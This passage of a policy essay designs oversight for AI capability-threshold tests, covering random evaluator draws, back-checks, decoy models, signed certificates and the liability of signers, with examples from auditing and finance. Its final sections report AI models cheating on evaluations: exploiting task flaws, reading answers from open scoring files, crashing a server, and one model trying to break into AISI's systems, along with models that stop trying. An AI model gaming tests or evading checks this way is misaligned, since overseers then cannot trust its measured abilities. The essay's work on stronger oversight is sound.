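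The likely reason is that the regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose its own inspections, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than a direct comparison would be. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its targeting could have been better.

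The two experiments seem to disagree about randomness because they took the choice away from different people. The audit experiment took it from the factory, which wanted a lenient auditor, while the inspection experiment took it from the regulator, which mostly wanted to find polluters. A halt trigger should therefore use an evaluator drawn by lot, so that the developer can't choose one, but let that evaluator decide where in the model to look for dangerous abilities.

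Back-checks can combine random and targeted selection. A regulator could repeat a random share of each evaluator's work, so that every evaluator faces a check, and spend the rest of its checking budget on runs with suspicious logs. The draw for evaluators should also take place within each field, because an open draw might send a specialist in computer security to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses.

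### The US Senate's rating board

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Many of those top grades proved badly wrong in the 2008 financial crisis.

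Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board, made up mostly of investors, that would choose the credit rating agency for each security's first rating. HousingWire, a trade publication, reported at the time that the board would assign agencies at random. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the Senate, Franken (2013) described a process less like a lottery, in which the board would consider each agency's capacity, expertise and, eventually, track record.

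The amendment passed with a large majority, including 11 Republicans, but the final law weakened it. The law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea first. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC was then to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

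The SEC published its study in December 2012, about five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study compared an assignment system with two alternatives. One was to expand an existing programme that gives rival agencies the data behind a rating so that they can publish their own, and the other was to change how agencies are paid. The study recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step. It also raised the objection that, under the Senate's plan, a bank could still shop around by hiring a second agency and publishing that agency's rating beside the assigned one.

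At the roundtable in May 2013, the head of a smaller agency supported assignment by rotation, while a representative of Standard & Poor's, one of the three largest agencies, warned that a government system could slow markets. In July, Franken complained that the SEC had still not proposed meaningful reforms. In the 2021–2022 Congress, House Financial Services Committee Democrats were still circulating a draft bill to create such a board.

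The SEC's objection is easy to answer in a threshold test, because a developer can commission as many other tests as it likes but only the drawn evaluator's result can clear the model. The delay is more concerning. Congress let the SEC decide whether an assignment system was appropriate, and the companies that profited from the existing system had years to argue that it wasn't. A law on halt triggers should itself require the draw and leave only the details to the regulator. Even that requirement may not last. Vannutelli reports that large Italian municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee in 2019, after negotiating with the national government.

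### When the evaluators differ

Choosing evaluators by lot does not make them equally good. In the United States, the offices that decide on federal disability benefits assign applications to examiners more or less at random. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand used this random assignment in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013) to compare lenient examiners with strict ones. They estimated that about 23% of applicants were marginal cases, whose chance of entering the programme depended on which examiner they got.

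The effect on a halt trigger can be large. Suppose the pool has ten evaluators, and the trigger is again 100 successes on 200 tasks. Seven evaluators are strong at elicitation and get a 55% success rate from the model, which should set off the trigger. The other three are weak and get only 47%. A strong evaluator's test falls short of the threshold 7% of the time, and a weak evaluator's test does so 78% of the time.

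A developer that wants to avoid a halt and is free to choose will pick a weak evaluator, so the test misses the threshold 78% of the time. With a lottery, the chance is

0.3 × 78% + 0.7 × 7% ≈ 28%

The lottery removes most of the developer's advantage, but the risk is still 28%, four times the risk with a strong evaluator. Most of that risk comes from the weak evaluators.

Drawing two evaluators, and letting either of them set off the trigger, reduces the risk much further. Both evaluators are weak in only one draw out of 15. If they work separately on different tasks, both miss the threshold about 7% of the time overall, the same as for a single strong evaluator. It also causes more wrongful halts. A model with a true success rate of 45% sets off the trigger about 17% of the time with two strong evaluators, instead of 9% with one.

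A regulator that finds 17% too high could draw a third evaluator whenever the first two disagree, and follow the majority.

| Who tests | Misses a model that should trigger a halt | Wrongly halts a 45% model, if all evaluators are strong |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, drawn by lot | 28% | 9% |
| Two drawn, either can fire the trigger | 7% | 17% |
| Two drawn, both must agree to fire it | 50% | 1% |
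| Two drawn, a third settles disagreements | 18% | 2% |

Requiring both evaluators to agree is much worse than drawing only one, because a single weak evaluator can then block the halt. The choice between the second row and the last depends on how harmful a missed halt is compared with a wrongful one. For a capability that could help someone kill thousands of people, the second row is better, and a confirmation run could then reduce wrongful halts.

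### Finding the weak evaluators

Back-checks could show the regulator which evaluators are weak, but back-checks on the scale used in Gujarat would be too small for this. The colleges there measured an objective quantity with standard equipment. Someone checking an AI evaluator has to use their own prompts and tools, because repeating the evaluator's set-up would reproduce its weakness. The results are also noisy. If the checker repeats 20% of a 200-task test (40 tasks), chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, while the gap between a weak and a strong evaluator in the example is only 8 points. The regulator would have to average about eight such back-checks to reduce the standard deviation to 4 points, which could take years with only a few threshold tests a year.

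Repeating the full test would be more useful, and comparing the two runs task by task would reduce the noise further. Cost is a weak objection. Duflo and colleagues estimated that back-checks in Gujarat cost $180 per plant per year, when an audit's market price was about $500, and accepted that cost to improve the inspection of dye works and textile mills. Drawing two evaluators for every test already provides most of the benefit of a full repeat, because each evaluator's score checks the other's.

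Duflo and colleagues also discuss a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman. An employer who wants to know whether a cashier is honest can secretly add $20 to the till and see whether the cashier reports a surplus. The equivalent in Gujarat would have been to ask some factories to pollute more, which the researchers considered impractical. With AI it would be fairly easy. A regulator could keep a model whose abilities several strong teams have already measured, and occasionally send it to an evaluator under a code name. An evaluator who gets 47% from a model known to reach 55% is weak, unlucky or dishonest, and a few repeats would rule out bad luck. The model would have to be one the evaluator didn't recognise, since otherwise the evaluator would make a special effort.

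Once the regulator has such records, it could weight the draw by past performance, as Franken wanted for rating agencies. If each weak evaluator in the example had half the normal chance of selection, the risk of a missed halt with one evaluator would fall from 28% to about 19%.

### A very small pool

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and Italy has more than 150,000 accountants who may work as auditors. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and fewer still can do it in any one field, such as biological weapons.

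If evaluators are drawn by lot from a pool of three, a developer that wins over one of them gets a friendly tester in a third of its tests on average, compared with one test in 30 for a pool of 30. The developer could also realistically try to win over all three with research grants, free access or the prospect of jobs. The pool of credit rating agencies was also small. The SEC counted eight registered agencies that could rate securities backed by loans, and the three largest had issued about 94% of the ratings. A lottery among the eight would have either given most of the work to the same three or sent huge deals to agencies with hardly any experience.

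Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further. METR, for example, gets free use of several leading developers' models. A strict rule would bar it from testing any of those developers' models, while a lenient one would let it test companies its research depends on. The regulator could avoid this problem by legally requiring developers to provide access and paying for it from the common fund, so that METR would owe them nothing for it.

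Italy's experience suggests that a lottery can attract new evaluators, because newcomers no longer need to know a mayor. Almost 14,000 accountants without municipal experience joined the list and made up about 60% of the pool. Vannutelli found that the improvement in small towns' finances came largely from towns that drew one of these newcomers. But a newer summary of the study, also called *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, adds that the effects were larger when the auditor had more expertise. Newcomers have fewer ties to the people they audit, but they may know less about what to look for.

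For AI, the regulator could draw individual specialists by lot instead of organisations. Sixty qualified people from universities, government institutes and private firms would make a better pool than four organisations, and each test could combine two experienced people with three newcomers. A government institute could supply the team's computers, software and legal cover. Other countries' institutes could also lend staff, although few governments would want to show foreign officials how to elicit a weapons capability.

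A regulator with only three or four evaluators might do better to use two on every test and rotate the pairs than to choose by lot. A draw among so few adds little protection, since the developer can prepare for any of them.

### Who controls the list

Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but it gives a good deal of influence to whoever admits evaluators to the pool and decides on exclusions. That person can change a test's result without handling the test.

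In the example, suppose the developer persuades the regulator to exclude five of the seven strong evaluators, perhaps because they have criticised the company in public, leaving two strong evaluators and three weak ones. The draw is still fair, but a single drawn evaluator now misses the threshold about 50% of the time instead of 28%. Two evaluators who can each fire the trigger miss it about 22% of the time instead of 7%. Admitting too many evaluators can also raise the miss rate. If the regulator adds ten weak ones to the original pool to increase competition, a single drawn evaluator misses the threshold about 53% of the time.

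Letting the developer refuse an evaluator is nearly as harmful. If the developer knows which evaluators are strong and may reject one without giving a reason, it will reject a strong one and hope for a weak one in the second draw. The chance of a missed halt then rises from 28% to about 45%. In Italy only the auditor can refuse, and the town has to accept the next name unless the person is legally ineligible. A developer could still pressure a strong evaluator to decline, so the regulator should publish every refusal and the reason for it.

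An entrance exam would limit the regulator's discretion over admission. Each applicant would test a model that strong teams have already measured, and would have to get it to succeed on at least 102 of 200 tasks. About 89% of strong applicants would pass, but only 14% of weak ones. If the ten evaluators in the example all took this exam, the chance of a missed halt when one evaluator is drawn would fall from 28% to roughly 11%. The exam measures ability, but an evaluator who works hard to get into the pool may do less once admitted, so decoys and back-checks are still necessary.

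Exemptions are harder to quantify. A regulator may have to decide whether a grant from a developer's charitable foundation is a conflict of interest, or whether a test is too urgent to wait for an evaluator with security clearance. It could publish each decision with its reasons before the draw and apply the same rule to every developer. An outside body could hear appeals from excluded evaluators, because they are the most likely to notice that the list has been arranged to suit someone.

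## Making an official sign personally

Under personal sign-off, a named official at the certifying body signs a statement that the model has or has not reached the threshold, and is accountable if the statement is wrong. Similarly, a regulator's reason for excluding an evaluator is easier to challenge when a particular person has signed it.

### What the statement has to contain

A signature can identify the responsible person, make that person check the evidence, and expose them to punishment or a lawsuit. Each purpose needs its own wording.

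| Purpose | What the statement must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | The signer's name and office, and the exact facts certified | "The model with this hash solved 96 of 200 tasks and has not reached the threshold." |
| Make the person check | The evidence the signer has personally seen | "I read the full logs of 20 tasks drawn at random and of all 12 crashes." |
| Create liability | Every deviation the signer knows of, and a declaration that they know of no others | "The executor changed one prompt on 3 May. I know of no other deviation." |

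The facts have to be specific enough to disprove, unlike a statement that testing was "satisfactory". The list of evidence gives the signer a reason to open the logs, because the server records who opened which file. The list of deviations matters in court because showing that someone left a known problem off a signed list is much easier than showing what they were thinking.

No single person can honestly sign for everything. Only the developer knows whether it submitted its strongest model and handed over all the logs, so one of its executives should sign for both, while the certifier's official should sign for the verdict.

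### When a signer will certify "not reached"

Suppose the official thinks there is a probability p that the model has reached the threshold. Let M be the penalty for missing a trigger and F the penalty for a false halt. Certifying "not reached" carries an expected penalty of p × M, and certifying "reached" carries one of (1 − p) × F. An official who wants the smaller expected penalty will certify "not reached" only if

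p < F/(F + M)

If M is nine times F, the cutoff is 10%, so the official will halt training even when the model has probably not reached the threshold. The cutoff rises to 90% if F is nine times M, and to 100% if the law punishes only false halts, because M is then zero. At 100%, the official will declare a halt only when certain. Whoever sets the penalties therefore also sets the cutoff, perhaps without realising it.

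Suppose the official in the running example of 200 tasks starts with even odds between the 55% model, which should halt training, and the 45% model, which should not. Each success multiplies the odds of the stronger model by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same number. After 94 successes and 106 failures, p is about 8%. After 95 successes it is about 12%, so an official with a 10% cutoff will clear the model at 94 but not at 95.

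| Penalties | Cutoff for p | Highest score the signer will clear | Misses a 55% model | Wrongly halts a 45% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is nine times F | 10% | 94 | 1% | 26% |
| M is three times F | 25% | 97 | 4% | 14% |
| F is nine times M | 90% | 105 | 26% | 1% |
| Only false halts are punished | 100% | 200 | 100% | 0% |

A registered decision rule removes most of this choice, because the official must declare a halt at 100 successes whatever the penalties are. But the official still decides how to treat crashes, what to exclude and whether the test was valid, and the same penalties will influence those decisions.

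The official's decision depends on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one set in law. A false halt is obvious at once, and a developer losing millions of dollars a day will complain about it, while a missed trigger may come to light years later or never. If the law sets the penalty for a missed trigger (M) at nine times the penalty for a false halt (F), but only one missed trigger in 15 is penalized while every false halt is, the expected M is only 0.6 times F. The cutoff then rises from 10% to about 63%.

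An official who can postpone the decision without consequences will prefer delay to either verdict. This is another reason to pause training automatically when the certifier misses its deadline.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Richard Scrushy

The best-known law of this kind is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its criminal provision, in the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to attach a written statement to each periodic financial report, certifying that it complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million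 if the false certification is wilful.

Under a separate civil provision, the two officers state that they have reviewed the report, evaluated the company's internal controls, and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers.

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, 15 former executives had pleaded guilty. The five former chief financial officers among them testified against Scrushy, including Weston Smith, who had admitted certifying a false report. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Scrushy on every count, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported.

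The jury acquitted Scrushy of the certification charge along with the others. The Los Angeles Times (2005) explained that jurors who did not believe he had tried to cheat shareholders would logically not find that he had certified false reports. His signature added little to the case, because prosecutors still had to prove what he knew.

A single jury verdict is weak evidence about a law, and observers thought Scrushy had carefully cultivated support in his home town. Civil cases against him, which required only that a claim be more likely true than not, went better for the plaintiffs. He settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a court found him liable to HealthSouth for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

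If the law punishes officials only for signing statements they know are false, it gives them a reason not to check whether those statements are true. For a halt trigger, the law should also punish recklessness, and civil fines would probably deter officials more than the remote threat of prison.

### Signed audits in Britain, named auditors in America

Auditing provides the closest thing to a test of what a personal signature adds. Audit firms used to sign their reports on company accounts only in the firm's name. Since 2008, Britain has required the partner in charge to sign personally.

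Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Abnormal accruals fell. These are bookkeeping adjustments that a company's business does not explain, and they can be a sign of manipulated earnings. Fewer companies just reached an earnings target, according to a summary of the results in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. Audit fees rose significantly. The requirement coincided with the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to take care. However, Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results generally still pointed to better audits.

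Under British law, the signing partner takes on no extra civil liability by being identified. If the signature improved audits, it probably did so through the partner's reputation or sense of responsibility rather than a new threat of being sued.

The US audit regulator also considered requiring a signature, but since 2017 has instead required a public filing that names the partner. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that any immediate effect on audit quality or fees was limited to certain measures, comparison groups or types of company. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that quality and fees both rose significantly in the rule's first year. The effect is probably small, since it depends so much on the choice of comparison. Comparing the US with Britain cannot show that signing works and naming does not,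 because Britain introduced both at once and the two countries differ in many other ways.

*U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) is more directly relevant to a halt. It examines going-concern warnings, in which an auditor reports serious doubt that a company will survive the next year. Once partners were named, auditors gave more of these warnings, and more of the warnings were false alarms. The decision rule predicts this if a partner's reputation suffers more from a collapse that nobody warned about than from an unnecessary warning. A named certifier could instead become more reluctant to call a halt, because an unnecessary halt would be more embarrassing than a missed one.

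Naming the person who signs can also have side effects. Deng, Kim and Ye use a theoretical model in *Audit Partner Identification* in which partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers, and suggest that such effects help explain the mixed findings. In a threshold test, a fixed fee from a common fund would avoid this problem.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, moving the signature line seemed to be a much easier way to encourage honesty. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Other researchers cited the finding hundreds of times, and governments tried it on their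 own forms.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with 5,794 participants, none of which showed the effect. The team included all five of the original researchers. The last study repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and a pre-registered analysis, and the difference in cheating was close to zero.

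Kristal and colleagues also raised doubts about the insurance data. Before the experiment began, customers who would sign at the bottom had driven about 75,000 miles on average, and those who would sign at the top had driven about 60,000. Random assignment of so many people should not produce a gap that large. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month, in a notice dated 13 September according to Mazar (2023) in *Living #100*.

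The failed replication tested the effect of where people sign, not whether signing matters. Kristal and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to compare signing with not signing. Participants in most of their studies also faced no penalty for lying, whereas an official could lose a career. A regulator can put the signature anywhere on the certificate, and should focus on the content and the penalties.

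### Britain's senior managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, makes senior managers at banks and other financial firms responsible for areas of work, not just for a document they sign. Each manager has a written statement of these responsibilities. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

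The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has seldom taken formal action against the senior managers it investigates. Of the investigations it closed from 2022 to 2024, 30 had a recorded outcome, according to figures it released under a freedom of information request. Of these, 28 ended without formal action, two ended with a fine or public censure, and none led to a ban. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* puts the share of senior management posts under FCA investigation at about 0.02%. The pace has picked up a little since. The law firm Ashurst counts seven new cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three against chief executives.

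According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, the regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked better at deterring misconduct than at producing cases. They may be right, but the figures can't confirm it, because there would be few penalties whether managers behaved well or regulators couldn't prove their cases. Nobody has measured managers' conduct directly, the way engineering colleges measured pollution in Gujarat.

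The regime also requires firms to certify each year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. Several consultation respondents described that certificate as a formality, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Large firms make thousands of these assessments. The government plans to remove the requirement from the statute and, with the regulators, to halve the burden of the whole regime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a bill was before the House of Lords in July 2026. An official who certifies a handful of threshold tests a year is less likely to sign by habit, unless the official must also sign dozens of routine forms.

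### How a signature moves the work downward

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over one weekend. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had signed an attestation that the supplier, SABIS, was ready.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the evidence behind that signature. Abarca's attestation dealt with the supplier in one paragraph, which relied on a letter from SABIS. In the letter, SABIS expressed confidence but noted that some tests were unfinished. It also referred to confirmations it had received, or expected to receive, from its own suppliers. Those confirmations contained caveats, and the regulator described them as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". The board saw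 neither the letter nor the caveats, because Abarca had not attached the letter and nobody had put it in the board's papers.

Someone at each level had decided how much doubt to pass upward. If three people in a chain each pass on a serious doubt four times out of five, the person at the top hears it only about half the time. The same could happen in a threshold test. An engineer notices that the model stopped trying on some tasks, the team leader reports "minor anomalies", and the certifier's official signs a statement that the executor has confirmed the results.

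The regulator fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. The penalty came nearly five years after the failure and was the first for a breach of the senior managers' own conduct rules. TSB paid the two regulators £48.65 million. A fine of £81,620 might be too small to make an official risk an employer's anger rather than miss a trigger.

Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* concludes from the case that a manager may trust other people's confirmations but should verify them, attach them to any assurance to the board, and look again when earlier problems suggest a supplier is struggling. For a threshold test, the official should attach every internal confirmation to the certificate and ask a random sample of the people who wrote them what they left out. The sample should include engineers, who are most likely to have seen any problems.

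Splitting duties can also help here. Iain Hunter was at various times chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer of Wyelands Bank. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* suggests that combining the first two posts may have weakened the bank's independent control of risk. The regulator fined Hunter £119,000, partly for failing to take reasonable steps over limits on large loans. It also criticised statements made to it that he had not adequately verified.

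### Hedged wording and lawyers

A signer who can't delegate the work can weaken the statement instead. They can replace "The model has not reached the threshold" with "on the basis of the tests performed, and to the best of my knowledge, we have no evidence that the model has reached the threshold". The second version stays true even if the tests were poor, and it is even safer for the signer if nobody looked very hard for evidence.

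Some hedges are justified, since a test with a 7% chance of missing a capable model can't support an unqualified statement that a model lacks the capability. The regulator should therefore write the statement that officials sign, with blanks for the score, the error rates and any deviations from the test plan. An official could add reservations in a separate box, and a reservation about the test's validity would automatically lead to a new test.

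Personal sign-off gives lawyers more influence, because somebody has to decide whether a changed prompt is a "material" deviation, and an official facing a personal penalty will ask a lawyer before asking an engineer. The lawyer may sensibly advise the official not to request a document that could cause trouble later. Requiring every signer to read a fixed list of evidence would make that advice useless.

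People can also be penalised for approving statements that others drafted. In 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA about its chief executive Jes Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Others drafted the letter, but Staley confirmed that it was accurate, and the FCA found that he had recklessly approved misleading statements. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that a tribunal upheld a substantial penalty against Staley in 2025, and describes the case as part of a trend towards punishing senior managers who fail to disclose important information. The FCA had to show only recklessness, whereas Scrushy's prosecutors had to prove knowledge.

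### Who has to sign under the AI rules

As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a named person to certify whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists what the California and New York laws and an Illinois bill have in common, and the list does not include a personal signature.

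California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, came closer. It would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Under an earlier version, a signer who lied could have been prosecuted for perjury, but the sponsor removed the criminal penalty after opponents criticized it.

Current proposals in Congress mostly target companies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and licensed outside verifiers whom the largest developers would have to hire. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces civil penalties under the SAFE AI Act but doesn't mention a named signer. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* discusses a federal proposal,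 which it compares in structure to Sarbanes-Oxley, under which developers would designate senior compliance staff. That would make those staff responsible for compliance, but it falls short of having them sign for a test result. The essay also warns that such reviews tend to become box-ticking unless the law sets a minimum standard.

Companies' rules identify decision-makers, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, but no law punished those people for a wrong decision. Under legislation Anthropic has proposed, the company would certify that it complies with its safety framework, and the law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about its compliance.

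The amended S-1 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold may be the closest existing example of personal sign-off, somewhat by accident. US law requires a company's chief executive, its finance chief and a majority of its directors to sign an S-1, and they can be liable to investors for material misstatements in it. But the law protects people who buy the shares, and a missed threshold could endanger many people without costing shareholders anything.

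### Liability for bad luck

The main argument against personal liability is that competent people will refuse the job. They would have good reason to if the law punished every wrong verdict. With the 7% miss rate of an honest single run, an official who followed the protocol perfectly for ten models that should trigger a halt would have roughly an even chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Careful candidates would notice this before accepting the post, and the regulator could be left with less careful ones.

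There is little direct evidence on how many officials would refuse to sign. When British audit partners had to start signing, companies still found auditors, but fees rose. The increase could reflect extra work or a charge for extra risk. But very few people can judge a frontier threshold test, so a regulator could run out of candidates much sooner.

The usual reply is to propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Directors who sign an S-1 already have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed what they signed. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers immunity from some civil suits if they disclosed how their models work and where they fail, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. That bill would protect companies, but a similar rule could protect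 individual signers.

For a threshold test, the official would be protected after applying the registered decision rule, reading the required logs, attaching the internal confirmations and listing every known deviation. The official would lose that protection by hiding something or recklessly ignoring a warning. This checklist could become a formality, so the required logs should be chosen at random and an inspector should occasionally question the official about them.

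The safe harbour has to cover both kinds of mistake. If it protected the official only from the penalty for a missed trigger, M would fall to zero while F stayed in place, and the decision rule would again favour clearing almost every model. If it protects an official who follows the registered rule equally, whether the result is to halt training or clear the model, neither penalty applies and the official has no personal reason to depart from the rule. The legislature can then set the level of caution openly by choosing the trigger score, and keep the penalties for dishonesty and neglect.

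That protection must cover lawsuits by the developer, which could ruin an official even if the developer lost. The law should also forbid developers to pay the fines of executives who sign for the model and the logs, because signers whose employer pays their fines have very little reason to check. British rules already forbid financial firms to pay their employees' regulatory fines.

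## One halt test under all four measures

A safe harbour for officials who follow the registered rule protects them only if the protocol has a rule for the situation they face. This section describes an invented test that goes wrong in a situation the protocol does not cover.

Suppose a law halts the training of any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The halt applies if a model succeeds on at least 50% of 200 hacking tasks, with one run per task. All four measures are in force. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses one evaluator drawn at random for each test instead of two.

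### Forty-six days

The calendar counts from the day the developer fixes the model.

| Day | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| −150 | Designer | Publishes the method, enters the hashes of 2,000 sealed tasks in the ledger and leaves a copy in escrow |
| −149 | Developer | Starts training |
| 0 | Developer | Enters a hash of the model, and an executive signs that the company has no stronger one |
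| 1 | Regulator | Uses a public random number to draw the evaluator and 200 of the tasks |
| 3 | Developer | Hands over the model |
| 3–17 | Evaluator | Tunes prompts and tools on practice tasks, then freezes them |
| 18–31 | Evaluator | Runs the 200 tasks, freezes the logs and sends coded answers to the certifier |
| 45 | Certifier's official | Signs the verdict, at the latest |
| 46 | Evaluator | Opens the seals on the 200 tasks and publishes them |

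The evaluator has the model for 28 days, or 20 business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice treats this as the minimum for most evaluations, but that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got one week. With three weeks or less, testers usually have no time to repeat a failed test.

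METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that about 1,000 runs should take a day, but the whole job takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious runs by hand.

### Twenty-four disputed runs

On day 31 the logs contain 94 clean successes, 82 clean failures and 24 runs that nobody knows how to count. In 13 of those 24, the model got the answer through a flaw in the task, for example by reading it from a scoring file the designer had left open. In the other 11, a tool crashed. The designer had written a rule for refusals but had not foreseen either case.

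| Treatment of the 24 runs | Success rate | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94 of 176 (53.4%) | Fires |
| Count them as failures | 94 of 200 (47%) | Does not fire |
| Count them as successes | 118 of 200 (59%) | Fires |

If the law had set the trigger at "100 successes" instead of "50%", leaving the runs out would not have caused a halt.

Something very similar happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A halt trigger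 set at 24 hours would have fired under two of the three treatments. METR considered none of the figures robust, and based its view of the model partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Twenty-four disputed runs in 200 (12%) is realistic. The AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five models for cheating in its hacking tests, and all five tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Successful cheating seems to be rarer. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it in at least 4.8% of runs on one hacking benchmark and in well under 1% on two others (*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*).

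A ruling could also treat the exploits and the crashes differently. If the 13 exploits count as failures and the 11 crashes drop out, the model has solved 94 of 189 tasks (49.7%), and training continues. But in one of the 13 runs, the model flooded a server with requests until it stopped working, as Hamin and Edelman saw models do. If someone counts that run as a crash, the score becomes 94 of 188, exactly 50%, and the trigger fires.

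Existing guidance wouldn't settle the matter. The International Network's best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators to other guidance for problems specific to tests where a model uses tools.

### Who rules on the deviation

Whoever decides how to count the 24 runs decides whether training stops. The law could give that power to the evaluator, the protocol's author, the certifier or a separate panel.

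The evaluator knows the runs best, and at METR the evaluator's own reviewers make these decisions today. But the evaluator may have contributed to the number of disputed runs through its choices during elicitation, as METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators may also have their own rules, so with a lottery the verdict could depend on which evaluator is drawn.

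The author knows what each task was for, which matters because Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. But the author also made the 13 flawed tasks and may prefer a ruling that makes them look sound. The author should therefore have no vote, but should give evidence by writing a note on each task's purpose before the test.

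If the certifier made the ruling, the same person would have to write the rule, apply it and sign the result. The certifier already settles disputes about individual marks and exclusions, but does so by applying a rule that someone else wrote. The safe harbour wouldn't protect the certifier here, because there is no registered rule to follow, so personal penalties would again influence the decision. A certifier who mainly fears missing a trigger would count the exploits as successes.

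A panel of three specialists, drawn from a separate list, has no earlier decision to defend. The certifier could ask it a general question, such as how to count a run in which the model reached the goal through a flaw in the task, without revealing the score. The members would still know that counting such runs as successes makes a halt more likely, but they couldn't tell whether their answer would change the verdict. To keep it that way, the certifier would have to send the panel every such dispute, including those that wouldn't change the verdict. A panel takes time, somebody has to appoint it, and it adds people who have to keep dangerous material secret. It is still the best of the four options, because each of the others would be judging its own work or signing a verdict based on its own ruling.

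The right answer to the panel's question depends on the threshold. A model that reads the answer to a biology question from an open file has shown nothing about its knowledge of viruses. In a hacking test, the shortcut may be the ability that the law is meant to guard against. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Scoring that run as zero would be correct under the rules but would badly understate the danger.

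Panels could build up rules over time. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes AI systems that review logs using a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of each kind and an "other" category for the rest. Each panel ruling could move one case out of "other" and into the next protocol.

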